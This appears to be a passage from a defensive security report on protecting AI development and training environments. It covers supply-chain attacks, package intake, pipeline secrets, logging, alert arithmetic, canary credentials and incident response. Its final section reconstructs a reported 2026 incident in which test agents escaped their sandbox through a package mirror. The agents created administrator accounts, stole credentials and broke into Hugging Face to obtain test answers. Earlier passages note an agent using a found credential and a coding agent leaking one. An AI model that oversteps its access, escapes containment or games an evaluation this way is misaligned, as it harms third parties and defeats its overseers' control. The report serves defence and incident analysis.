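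Lightning AI, which publishes the package, was still investigating the cause when it last updated its advisory on 12 May, which OSV reproduces in *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026). The best available evidence is in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, which Costa wrote for Safety, a company that sells package security. Lightning AI's pipeline normally publishes three related packages within five seconds and leaves a record on GitHub. The malicious versions covered only one of the three packages, left no such record, and came from a machine with a much newer version of Python. Costa concludes that the attacker used valid publishing rights outside the pipeline, most likely on a developer's machine, but adds that the evidence does not show how the attacker got those rights.

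PyPI quarantined the malicious versions within hours. Users who had pinned the previous version were safe, and Lightning AI could have closed this route by allowing only its pipeline to publish. OSV lists the advisory under pytorch-lightning, but Costa found the malicious releases only under lightning. A company checking its machines should therefore search for both names.

The projects' own pages were an unreliable source of warnings during both attacks. The LiteLLM owner's account closed the public report on GitHub, and bots flooded the discussion. An account linked to Lightning AI closed one researcher's warning within about a minute. A security team should therefore follow PyPI and the public vulnerability databases as well as the projects themselves.

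### An intake procedure for outside code and data

Most of the controls that would have helped in these cases fit into a single procedure for bringing in packages, models and datasets:

1. A researcher requests a specific item and gives a reason. A reviewer confirms that the publisher is genuine.
2. A service downloads the item, with everything it depends on, into a quarantine area that ordinary workloads cannot read.
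3. The service scans the files. It compares a package with its public source code, and converts a pickle model to safetensors on a disposable machine.
4. It writes the exact version and hash of every file into a lock file.
5. It signs the approved hashes with the company's own key.
6. It publishes the approved copies to an internal mirror, the only source that workloads may use.
7. It records where each item came from, who approved it and which projects use it.

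The comparison in step 3 would have flagged both LiteLLM and Lightning, because neither had a matching release on GitHub. Some genuine packages also differ from their source code, for example because the build adds compiled files, so a person has to look at unexplained differences.

The lock file needs hashes as well as version numbers, so that the installer refuses any file that has changed since approval. PyPI warns that Python's common `pip freeze` command records only the versions. The signature lets a cluster reject anything that did not come through intake, but neither check catches a harmful file that was approved by mistake.

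The mirror must never replace an internal package with a public one of the same name. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to PyPI with the same name as a package that PyTorch's nightly builds used from PyTorch's own server, and users' installers downloaded the PyPI copy instead. The mirror also needs its own network limits, since a shared package service can become a route out of the development environment.

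Keeping a record of where packages, models and datasets came from saves the most time after an attack. On learning of a compromise like LiteLLM's, a company with good records can list the affected projects in minutes, including those that received the package through a plugin, instead of searching every machine while the stolen credentials still work.

When intake is slow, researchers bypass it by copying files from their laptops. Packages on the cluster that are missing from the mirror are evidence of this. Routine updates from known publishers should go through automatically, so that reviewers have time for new publishers, unusual file types and models that need to run their own code. The 30-employee medical company can manage without a mirror at first. It could use lock files with hashes and load only safetensors models from publishers it has checked.

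### When to wait before installing a new release

PyPI advises developers to set their installers to ignore very new releases, such as those less than three days old. The wait gives researchers and PyPI's staff time to find malware. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after 2 hours and 32 minutes, and Telnyx, another package that attackers compromised that week, after 3 hours and 42 minutes. Even a one-day wait would have avoided the malicious releases of both packages, and of Lightning.

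Waiting to install new versions would probably still help if everyone did it, though somewhat less than it does now, because there would be no early users to notice malware. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM attack only because it had installed the new version. But security companies also examine new packages automatically, and one of them, Socket, detected the Lightning attack in 18 minutes, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

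Waiting to install new versions also delays urgent fixes. The first attack on Marimo's notebook terminal came less than 10 hours after the flaw became public, so a three-day wait would have left an exposed server vulnerable for more than two days after that. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default.

That exception works only if somebody has identified the release as a security fix. The Transformers fix had no public catalogue entry for 81 days, so an automatic tool had little information to flag it as urgent. Waiting three extra days would have mattered little in that case, but a company that updates only after a security alert would have stayed vulnerable for months. The exception should depend on a public advisory, not on the release notes, because an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

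A sensible policy is to wait three days by default before installing an update, install confirmed security fixes immediately on anything that strangers can reach, and update everything else at least monthly. Waiting doesn't protect against accidental flaws that take months to find, such as the one in Transformers.

### Keep publishing keys out of tests and off laptops

A company also needs to protect what it builds itself. A build pipeline turns source code into something the company can run or publish, such as a package or container image. It downloads outside code and often holds powerful credentials, so one careless rule can let a stranger publish in the company's name.

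A project first has to decide which events may start a build. Many projects automatically test changes that outsiders propose, which means running the outsiders' code. PyPI advises projects to avoid GitHub's `pull_request_target` trigger, which can run a job with the main project's permissions when a stranger proposes a change. Even the title of a proposal can be dangerous if the pipeline inserts it into a command. In December 2024, attackers used this kind of script injection to publish malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package.

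After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff divided LiteLLM's pipeline into four stages, each in its own environment. A company could give the same stages these rules:

| Stage | What may start it | Secrets it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, which check small pieces of code | Any proposed change | None |
| Security scans | Any proposed change | None |
| Integration tests, which check the parts together | A change that a member of staff has read | Test accounts with a low spending limit |
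| Publishing | An approved release | One short-lived token for one package |

Security tools belong in the second row because they are also outside software, even if a team trusts them. The pipeline should pin all its tools, including the scanner, to a hash. On GitHub, a version label is not enough, because someone who takes over a project can move the label to different code.

Each build, like code from AI agents, should also run on a new machine that the company deletes afterwards. The LiteLLM malware tried to install a permanent back door, which could have altered later builds on a reused machine. New machines take longer to start because they have to fetch their packages again, but a nearby mirror recovers much of that time. Deleting the machine protects later builds but cannot undo a theft during the current one, so the limits on secrets are still needed.

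Keys for publishing packages should not be stored on a developer's laptop, where a browser, editor extension or AI agent could install something malicious. With PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature, the laptop doesn't need a key. The project names one build workflow, and only that workflow can get a short-lived publishing token, much as a training job gets its cloud token.

The Lightning attack is weaker evidence for this feature than it may seem. Costa found that torchmetrics, a related package that used Trusted Publishers, was untouched, but so were five of the six packages that still relied on long-lived tokens. The attacker's token may have worked for only one package, which is also an argument for narrowly scoped tokens.

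Trusted Publishers also lets PyPI attach a signed record of how a release was built. If a project's earlier releases had this record, a release without one stands out. Lightning's genuine releases had no such record, so users couldn't identify the malicious versions by its absence.

Someone who takes over the workflow can still publish, so PyPI recommends that a person review each release before the workflow receives its token. The reviewer should not be the person who started the release, and should approve it from a separate account with a hardware login key. Companies can apply the same rule to container images and models used only internally, because a training cluster will run a malicious internal image as readily as a public one.

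## Monitor activity, test the controls and respond

Every control sometimes fails. For example, a reviewer may approve a malicious release by mistake. The company then has to detect the intruder in its system logs and act before the damage spreads.

### What to record, and what is normal in research

Six kinds of record cover most steps of a typical breach:

| Event | Details to keep | Common in research | Reason to alert |
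|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Identity, device, address, method | Someone checking a run at 3 a.m. | A login that bypasses single sign-on, or a supplier's key in use from a new network |
| Permission change | Who changed what, for whom, with whose approval | New project labels | An identity that grants itself rights |
| Control-plane call | Identity, action, target, any refusal | Thousands of new containers an hour | A job that lists the cluster's secrets |
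| Read of model weights | Exact file, identity, destination | An evaluation job that loads one model hundreds of times | A read with no matching approval or scheduled job |
| Outbound traffic | Source, destination, daily and monthly totals | Large downloads | Large uploads, or small steady ones to an unfamiliar address |
| New administrator account | Creator and approver | Almost none | Every one |

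Elastic, which sells monitoring software, recommends combining records from the machines with records from Kubernetes and the cloud provider. A machine's records may show a program collecting credentials, but if the thief then uses them from somewhere else, only the control plane will record that use.

Software installations and bulk reads that would be alarming on a payroll server are routine on training machines. AI agents add to the noise by starting many short-lived containers and retrying failed commands.

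Elastic's approach is to lower the priority of noisy events, such as package installations on build machines, but keep alerts on for a few outcomes even when an approved agent causes them. Examples include a data-processing worker starting an unexpected command line, a program gathering credentials, and a new program contacting an unusual address. This is sensible because an intruder can change methods but usually still needs credentials and an outbound connection.

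Hawkins offers a more specific search for model theft on SageMaker. It finds any identity that lists the models, looks up the details of one and downloads files, all from one address within 24 hours. An identity that also uploads a file may have replaced a model. The search found a theft staged by his team, but that test doesn't measure how often it would flag a data scientist doing ordinary work. It would also miss an intruder who spread the steps over several days. Teams that use MLflow have to start its server with extra logging options before they can search for the same pattern.

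Logs can also leak secrets. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a November breach at a company that runs AI models for customers. It mentions two customers whose API keys had appeared in logs. A filter should remove secrets before a system writes the log entry, because deleting them later leaves copies in backups.

### Keep the records where an intruder cannot change them

An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can edit any log stored there. Each machine should therefore send its log entries within seconds to a separate cloud account that administrators of the research and training systems cannot open. The machines need permission to add entries but not to read or delete them. The storage should block anyone, including its own administrators, from changing or deleting entries until a set date.

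A chain of hashes makes tampering with the logs visible. Every hour, the log service computes a hash of the new records together with the previous hour's hash. Changing an old record would change every later hash, so a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere is enough to check the whole history.

None of this stops an intruder who controls a machine from switching off its logging or sending false records from then on. To detect disabled logging, each machine can send a short signal every minute, and the log service can alert someone when the signal stops. Clocks also need to agree, because investigators may have to match one system's records with another's, as ROME's developers did.

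At roughly one kilobyte per event, logging 10 million events a day takes 10 gigabytes of storage daily, or about 3.7 terabytes a year. This is small compared with a training corpus, and a year is a reasonable minimum for keeping logs. Anthropic's evaluation incident of January 2026 came to light only after a review that began in July, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days could not have investigated a similar case.

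### Why a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Suppose 10 of those 10 million daily events are malicious. Even a detector that catches 90 per cent of malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alerts a day (10,000,000 × 0.0001) and 9 true ones (10 × 0.9).

Fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts are real. If each takes five minutes to check, the company needs about 84 hours of work a day, which is more than ten people can do in eight-hour shifts. Those people would dismiss about 110 false alerts for every true one, and would probably start to dismiss the true ones from habit. Raising the catch rate from 90 to 100 per cent would hardly help, because it would add one true alert a day and leave the 1,000 false ones.

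Requiring two signals before anyone gets an alert helps far more, provided the signals are independent. If each has the rates above, the pair catches 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 malicious events a day and wrongly flags 10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.1 harmless ones a day, or one every ten days.

In practice, signals are seldom independent, because one harmless cause can set off both. When a team starts a new training run, a new identity reads an entire dataset and causes a jump in network traffic. Detectors for new identities, bulk reads and unusual traffic may all respond to that run. If 5 per cent of the harmless events that trigger the first signal also trigger the second, instead of 0.01 per cent, the pair raises 50 false alerts a day, and only about one alert in seven is real.

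Elastic notes that campaigns run by AI agents set off clusters of related alerts on one machine within minutes. Grouping these alerts saves time, but ten alerts from one machine may amount to a single piece of evidence.

A better pair of signals compares activity with approvals. For example, the system could raise an alert when the storage system records a read of the weights and the approval system has no matching request. A busy day of research can increase the number of reads, but it shouldn't produce unapproved ones. An intruder can evade any paired alert by avoiding one of its signals, so a few rare events, including the creation of any administrator account, should raise an alert on their own.

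The sum also counts individual events, but a defender mainly needs to detect the intruder. Suppose all ten malicious events belong to one break-in. A stricter detector might have only a 20 per cent chance of catching each one but wrongly flag just one harmless event in a million, or ten a day. Again assuming independence, its chance of catching at least one of the ten malicious events is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. However, the one event it catches could be the last, after the intruder has taken the data.

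### Plant credentials that nobody should use

A planted credential, also called a canary token, is a working key that opens nothing of value and alerts the security team when someone tries it. No employee or program has a reason to use it, so it avoids most of the false alarms that can outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. If each key is unique and stored in only one place, its use also shows where the thief found it.

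The best evidence that planted secrets can reveal breaches comes from Dragos, an industrial security company. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Moore's team planted secrets in about two million prompts and found breaches at three companies that run AI models for others. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the study ran from July to November and dates the earliest breach to mid-July. All three companies learned of their breaches from Dragos.

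The largest breach involved a couple of hundred keys for Amazon's cloud. Dragos had sent each key in exactly one request to one provider. The thief took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before a model ran, which suggested that the thief was copying traffic where it first arrived. The planted keys thus revealed both the theft and its approximate time and place.

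Dragos also recorded what the thief did next. In some cases the thief tested keys within hours, then listed storage, searched for more secrets and tried to add new users, making tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems. According to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, the keys belonged to empty accounts, so there was nothing to take. The same attacker appears to have carried out two of the breaches, using secrets from both providers on one rented server.

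Dragos sells security products, but its central finding is hard to dispute because a key sent only once can only have come from that request. The study does not measure how many breaches planted keys would miss. It would not have detected a thief who copied prompts but never tried the keys, so its count of three is a minimum.

The study covered services that run finished models, but some of the credentials it planted ended up in a development repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Together AI had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and stored them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository on GitHub. An outsider used it to download the samples, which included five of the planted credentials.

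A planted web link is weaker evidence of theft than a planted key. Dragos found that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. According to a Chinese-language account, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese model developer MiniMax explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and automatically visited some of them. If that is right, software opened the links and nobody stole the prompts, but customers who had asked for no data retention could still object.

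In a development environment, good places for decoy keys include notebooks, container settings, old backups and the traces of agents' sessions. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, describes a free tool from Tracebit that puts decoy Amazon credentials into build pipelines. Such a decoy might have warned LiteLLM's maintainers if the thieves had tried it before publishing their malicious versions.

Planting more keys raises the chance of detecting a thief who tries only some of the keys he finds. If a thief finds 20 keys and tries three at random, the chance of an alert is 15 per cent when one of the 20 is planted and about 51 per cent when four are. The security team needs a private register of the planted keys, because the company's own secret scanner may test one and set off the alarm. An AI agent may also try one, and the team should investigate that as it would any other use, because the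 agent in the *RSIGym* experiment also began by using a credential it had found.

Old planted keys should stay active. In one case, Dragos saw someone post a link in a workplace chat 24 days after it appeared in a prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

### What each kind of test proves

Monitoring shows what an intruder has done. To find out earlier whether the controls work, a company has to test them, and different tests support different conclusions:

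| Test | What a good result proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration check on every change | The written settings follow the company's rules | Whether the running system matches them, and whether the rules are sufficient |
| Connection attempts that must fail | Those particular routes are closed today | Other routes, and unknown software flaws |
| Staged intrusion | Staff noticed or stopped this team, using these methods | What a different intruder would try |
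| Automated testing with AI models | The models found no flaw in what they examined | Flaws they missed, and systems they did not examine |
| Outside audit | The controls exist, and staff followed them in the cases the auditor checked | Whether the controls would stop an intruder |

Configuration checks are quick enough to run before every change takes effect. The next step is to test the running system by attempting connections. In the five-zone plan, a script in each zone can try to reach the other four every day. Of the 20 attempts, the six permitted flows should work and the other 14 should fail. The script should also try to log in to production with research credentials. Each refused attempt should appear in the central log within about a minute, so these attempts also test the monitoring.

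A staged intrusion tests people as well as machines. The company hires a team, or uses its own, to pursue a goal such as copying a harmless file stored next to the weights. Only a few managers know about the exercise, and one of them can stop it at any time. Hawkins advises testing model replacement outside production so that an altered model cannot harm customers.

The team should record when it first got in, when the first alert came, when someone read the alert and when someone cut off its access. It can then compare these times with those of real attacks, such as the Kubernetes theft in which credentials left the cluster after 86 seconds.

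Detecting a few staged intrusions proves less than managers tend to assume. If security staff detect all ten attempts, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because staff who miss 26 per cent of attempts have about a 5 per cent chance of catching ten in a row. Even that estimate assumes that real intruders behave like the team hired to stage the attempts.

AI models make it possible to search for flaws far more often. Dragos' *Refuted by Default* describes a method that begins by mapping which parts of a system outsiders can reach, what those parts trust, and which of them touch something worth stealing. Hunter models then look for flaws that would help an attacker move through the mapped system, and verifier models try to refute each claim, for instance by pointing to an existing defence. Dragos has also joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing and uses Claude Mythos Preview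 to look for unknown flaws in its own products.

The verifiers address the base-rate problem, which arises here too. Suppose the hunters report 200 flaws, of which 10 are real. If the verifiers keep nine of the real ones and reject 95 per cent of the other 190, engineers receive about 19 reports instead of 200, and about half are correct. The testing models need the same containment as other agents. The company should also protect their list of unrepaired flaws, which would be very useful to a thief.

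### Why passing an audit doesn't mean an intruder would fail

An outside auditor compares a company's controls with a standard or with the company's own promises. This is worth paying for because an auditor has less reason than an employee to overlook shortcuts taken by staff, and customers can't inspect every supplier themselves. But auditors mostly examine documents, settings and samples of past decisions, and an intruder can exploit weaknesses in anything they didn't examine.

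Sampling alone can miss a serious gap. If staff skipped the second approval for 20 of 2,000 requests to read model weights, an auditor who checks 25 requests at random would have about a 78 per cent chance of seeing none of the 20. The audit may also leave out a forgotten server, or miss a setting that somebody changes after it ends.

A control can also work as described and still not stop an attack. NEAR AI offers a confidential mode that relies on hardware protection. On 8 November, an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran NEAR AI's models, to run code on one server. NEAR AI says the intruder could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. An auditor could have correctly confirmed that the mode was on without finding this possible exposure.

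The Dragos study directly compared providers' promises with their behaviour. Many providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts after processing them, yet some of the stolen requests carried that label. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that the company, which passes customers' requests to many providers, afterwards removed three of them. It also withdrew the label from 125 endpoints, the entry points for particular models, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter is now adapting the planted-secret method to test providers continuously, and it requires validation before an endpoint can regain the label. Customers could ask their own suppliers for similar tests alongside audit certificates.

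### Who responds, and who may stop a run

An alert is of little use if nobody acts on it, as the missed and late alerts of summer 2026 showed. Each alert should page a named security engineer and a named infrastructure engineer, day or night, and move to the next person if neither answers within five minutes. The message should include the identity, the machine and the owner of the job, so the engineers don't have to look them up.

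The company has to settle in advance who may stop what. Otherwise the engineer will spend the first hour looking for a manager.

| Action | Who may order it |
|---|---|
| Stop an evaluation or an agent's session | Anyone on call, or an automatic rule |
| Block a zone's outbound traffic | The security engineer on call |
| Stop a large training run | The security engineer on call, who tells the run's lead at the same time |
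| Take a customer service offline | The incident leader, with a senior manager who is also on call |

A stopped training run loses only the work since its last checkpoint, though research leaders may object to the third row because of the expense. For 1,000 A100 chips at $3 to $4 an hour each, losing half an hour of work would cost $1,500 to $2,000, and leaving the chips idle for another two hours would cost $6,000 to $8,000. A run on 100,000 chips would lose 100 times as much, so it is better to block outbound traffic first and stop the run only if the intruder can still do harm inside. Nobody should need the run lead's permission, because the lead is under the most pressure to continue.

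The engineer should normally disconnect a suspect machine from the network but leave it on, because switching it off erases its memory, which may contain the intruder's program or the keys it was using. The engineer then copies the memory and disk to the protected log account and records a hash of each copy. When the company deletes machines after every task, the evidence disappears with them, so the software that deletes them should have a hold setting that an alert turns on automatically.

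The company should next find everything the intruder could have reached. tl;dr sec summarises this as following the first alert to every related identity, credential, session and policy. The company should then cancel all of those credentials, whether or not the logs show that anyone used them. Keys that can create other keys come first, followed by access to the control plane. Changing a password may not end sessions that are already open, so those need cancelling separately.

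Owners often leave exposed keys active. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) found 221,303 still-active credentials in 6,003 public datasets. His company, Truffle Security, sells tools that scan for exposed credentials, but it is easy to verify that a key works.

Cancelling keys is not enough if the intruder has created new ones. The thieves in the Dragos study tried to add their own users, so the team also has to review every account, permission and scheduled job added since the intruder first got in. It should rebuild affected machines from images made before that date rather than clean them, and compare model files and checkpoints with the hashes in the registry. If the date is unknown, the intruder may have entered before the oldest suspicious event in the logs, so an image made well before that event is safer.

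A company should tell outsiders early if they need to act. A customer whose key was in a stolen file can cancel it the same day, but only if the company discloses the theft before its investigation is complete. The law or a contract may also set a deadline for notice. NEAR AI published its account on 9 November, a day after the activity on its server. It reported that the intruder had downloaded account details for about 100 users and reached 18 agents on an older system. It also listed what it had found no sign of, such as access to stored conversations. In its first notice, a company should also state what it doesn't yet know, so that a later correction doesn't look like concealment.

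A company also needs a reliable way to receive warnings from outsiders. All three providers in the Dragos study learned of their breaches from a stranger's message. Such a message is easy to lose in a general support inbox, so a company should publish a separate address for security reports and have the engineer on call read what arrives. The 30-employee medical company can pay an outside firm to answer alerts at night, but it should decide for itself who may take the letter service offline and who will telephone the clinics.

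Teams should practise the whole procedure at least twice a year, once with the usual incident leader absent. After a real breach, they should add the intruder's route to the daily connection attempts that must fail.

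## The July 2026 breach from OpenAI's test environment to Hugging Face, control by control

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking test. It had connected them to the break-in only the day before. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

Both companies published detailed accounts of the intrusion, so it can be followed unusually closely through their controls. Hugging Face released a technical timeline on 27 July, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises, and OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August.

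### A test without direct internet access

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find a flaw in a program and build a working attack on it. OpenAI ran it without the filters that stop its public models from doing such work. An internal research model, trained to work on hard problems for a long time, carried out most of the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

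Some of the tasks may have no solution. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. No person told the agents to attack anyone. Those that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere and reasoned that Hugging Face might store them.

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". The sandboxes could not contact the internet directly, but they could install software through JFrog's package mirror, Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own machines.

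### A package service with its own way out

Artifactory needed an internet connection to fetch packages, so the sandboxes were closed off from the internet only as long as agents couldn't use Artifactory to fetch anything else. On 26 May, agents in earlier training runs used a flaw in Artifactory to reach other internet addresses through it.

OpenAI had also given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential, which let them write files as well as read packages. OpenAI meant most runs to work in isolation, but the credential let them exchange information without exploiting any flaw. On 26 June, agents used the credential and a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access to Artifactory, and created two administrator accounts.

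Giving each run its own read-only identity would have closed the exchange and shown which run was misbehaving. It might not have prevented the takeover, because the flaw turned an ordinary valid credential into an administrator's, and a run's own credential might have worked just as well.

### The June alert and the July restart

On 27 June, a security tool warned OpenAI of a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections on other machines. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the run was using Artifactory to reach further into the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

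The tool had worked and the responders had found the right run, so the failure was in the decision. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Port sweeps are normal in a hacking test, which may have made the alert look harmless. The two new administrator accounts were a much clearer sign, since no test run should create one. An alert on every new administrator account could have warned staff on 26 June, two weeks before the models entered Hugging Face.

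An even earlier warning came in late May, when an internal team saw disallowed internet access, as OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI still did not understand what this access meant for containment when it dealt with Artifactory in July.

On 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought Artifactory down. The next day, responders found that it had been taken over at administrator level, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The team removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the paths it knew to be vulnerable and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

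At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt Artifactory service. OpenAI had dealt with the flaws it knew about and removed the shared credential, but Artifactory still had an internet connection, still accepted requests from the sandboxes, and answered some of them without a login. Before restarting, the team needed evidence that agents could not get out of a sandbox. A supervised escape attempt, like those Anthropic now asks its testers to make, might have revealed the remaining route.

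On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead.

### From a dataset worker to several clusters

On 10 July, the agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, all with write access to the platform, in a public dataset. They had also taken over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, and used it as an outside base. Modal says the isolation of its own platform held.

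When a user uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's workers process it automatically, for instance to show its first rows. These workers ran in the production cluster and held production credentials. At 04:38 on 11 July, a malicious dataset made one worker return its settings, including secrets. At 16:07, another dataset made a worker run a command. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

The boundary between a stranger's file and a production machine failed. Hugging Face checked which web addresses a dataset could refer to, but the check did not cover files on the worker itself. If the worker had been a disposable machine with no secrets, the same dataset would have exposed almost nothing.

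Instead, each worker had a long reach. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis of Hugging Face's timeline by a company that sells access controls, describes three kinds of credential that the agents obtained from there:

- cloud keys and a database password with no expiry date, stored in the worker's settings
- temporary credentials for the machine underneath, from the cloud metadata service
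- tokens for more privileged programs in the cluster, because of an over-broad role

The cluster had no rule to block containers with full access to their host. By 19:53 the agents had administrator control of one machine, and they eventually reached 11, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026).

At 20:23, they read 136 keys from a single entry in the cluster's store of secrets. Anyone allowed to read that entry received all of them. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as writing, "Everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it."

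One of the keys gave access to the company's VPN, the private network that links its internal systems, and the agents enrolled devices in it 181 times. Another key belonged to a connector, an internal service through which staff and programs reached Hugging Face's clusters. The company had given the connector one credential for several clusters, with full administrator rights on each. Within one second of using this credential, the agents were administrators of two clusters, and they reached most of the others set up the same way.

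The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and got into five datasets of answers to security tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or packages. On 13 July, its security team cut off the agents' access, and the last recovered action came at 14:14.

### Late alarms at both companies

Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected the intrusion, and its AI-based system correctly linked their signals. But the system rated the alert too low to page the engineers on call, which delayed the response on Saturday 11 July while the agents were collecting keys. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

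In its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked material that contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the records from leaving the company. Other companies should choose and test such a model before an incident.

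OpenAI noticed later. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, while OpenAI's agents were still active in its own research network. At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of identities connected with Artifactory, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

During those five and a half hours, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets store at 14:43. They also became administrators of a research cluster. None of this contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face, but it shows how much damage can occur after an alert has reached the right people.

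On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This was twelve days after the first outside connection through the rebuilt Artifactory.

### Controls that failed and controls that held

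| Company | Control | Result | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Separation of test runs | Failed | A shared credential let them write to common storage |
| OpenAI | Package service as the only outside link | Failed | It fetched more than packages |
| OpenAI | Response to the 27 June alert | Failed | The run continued |
| OpenAI | Block on direct outbound connections | Held | Agents went through the package service instead |
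| Hugging Face | Isolation of dataset processing | Failed | Uploaded content ran beside production secrets |
| Hugging Face | Limits on workers' access to credentials | Failed | Workers could obtain the machine's identity |
| Hugging Face | Separation of secrets | Failed | One permission opened 136 keys |
| Hugging Face | Separation of clusters | Failed | One connector credential administered several |
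| Hugging Face | Alert severity | Failed | Nobody was paged in time |
| Hugging Face | Limits on changing cloud resources | Held | The cloud provider refused every attempted change |
| Hugging Face | Protection of the credential store and cluster keys | Held | It refused 84 operations |
| Hugging Face | Main production database closed to outside addresses | Held | Two connection attempts timed out |
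| Hugging Face | List of permitted web addresses for datasets | Held | It blocked the metadata service but did not cover local files |
| Hugging Face | Rules on what build jobs may do | Partly held | No change reached a release |

The controls that worked at Hugging Face were mostly permissions set in advance. They worked at any hour and however fast the attack moved, without anyone having to read an alert. Delinea emphasises this point and sells products that benefit from it, but the evidence that the permissions refused access comes from Hugging Face's own records.

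Two of these results are weaker than they look. The agents marked their most destructive cloud requests as dry runs, which check whether an action would be allowed without carrying it out. The refusals show that the permissions were right, but the agents were not trying to delete anything. For the build jobs, Delinea reports that execution policies blocked the agents' attempted compromise, but OpenAI adds that a draft change started a job, which sent a signal over the network before the draft was closed.

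### The scale, and where the two accounts differ

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, 44 per cent of them from 11 July. Most achieved nothing, and by Delinea's count only 271, about 1.5 per cent, belonged to the phases that reached Hugging Face's internal systems. A security team would have had to pick those out from the rest while the attack was under way.

Outsiders could not properly compare the two companies' versions until late August. When Hugging Face published its timeline, OpenAI had added only seven bullet points to its first statement, as Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, pointed out. The full accounts agree on the order of events but not on all the times:

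| Event | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the July activity | 8 July, 00:06 | 9 July, 02:28 |
| First commands in the application hosted by Modal | 9 July, 08:30 | 9 July, 04:01 |
| Theft of the VPN key | 11 July, 20:18 | 11 July, from 20:23 |
| Use of the connector credential | Around midnight on 11 July | 11 July, 22:43 |
| Outside machine joins the VPN | 12 July, 22:59 | 12 July, from 01:03 |
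| End | 19 July, in OpenAI's own network | 13 July, 14:14 |

The first and last rows differ because the two companies had different evidence. Hugging Face worked from its own records and from logs that the agents had left on the outside base, so its account starts when those logs do and describes a campaign of four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside its systems. OpenAI could also see what happened inside its own network before and after, so it traces the behaviour back to the spring.

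The gap of nearly 22 hours between the two VPN times is harder to explain. Many runs were active at once, and OpenAI may have logged a later enrolment than the first. A company investigating a similar breach should treat the earlier time as the start of the exposure, because a search that starts from the later time could miss a stolen key.

The two companies' accounts also differ in substance. In its first statement, OpenAI said the models took test answers from Hugging Face's "production database". Hugging Face says the agents never reached its main production database and read only an internal one that supports dataset processing. The companies also describe the connector differently. Hugging Face reports administrator rights on two clusters at once and access to most of the rest, whereas OpenAI confirms administrator-equivalent rights on one cluster and a privileged container in another.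 Hugging Face is better placed to know what happened on its own clusters.

Outside checks cover only part of these events. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis was limited to 7 to 13 July. It therefore leaves out the decision of 27 June and the late detection on 19 July, the events that best show how OpenAI responds to alerts.

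### Which remedies would have broken the chain

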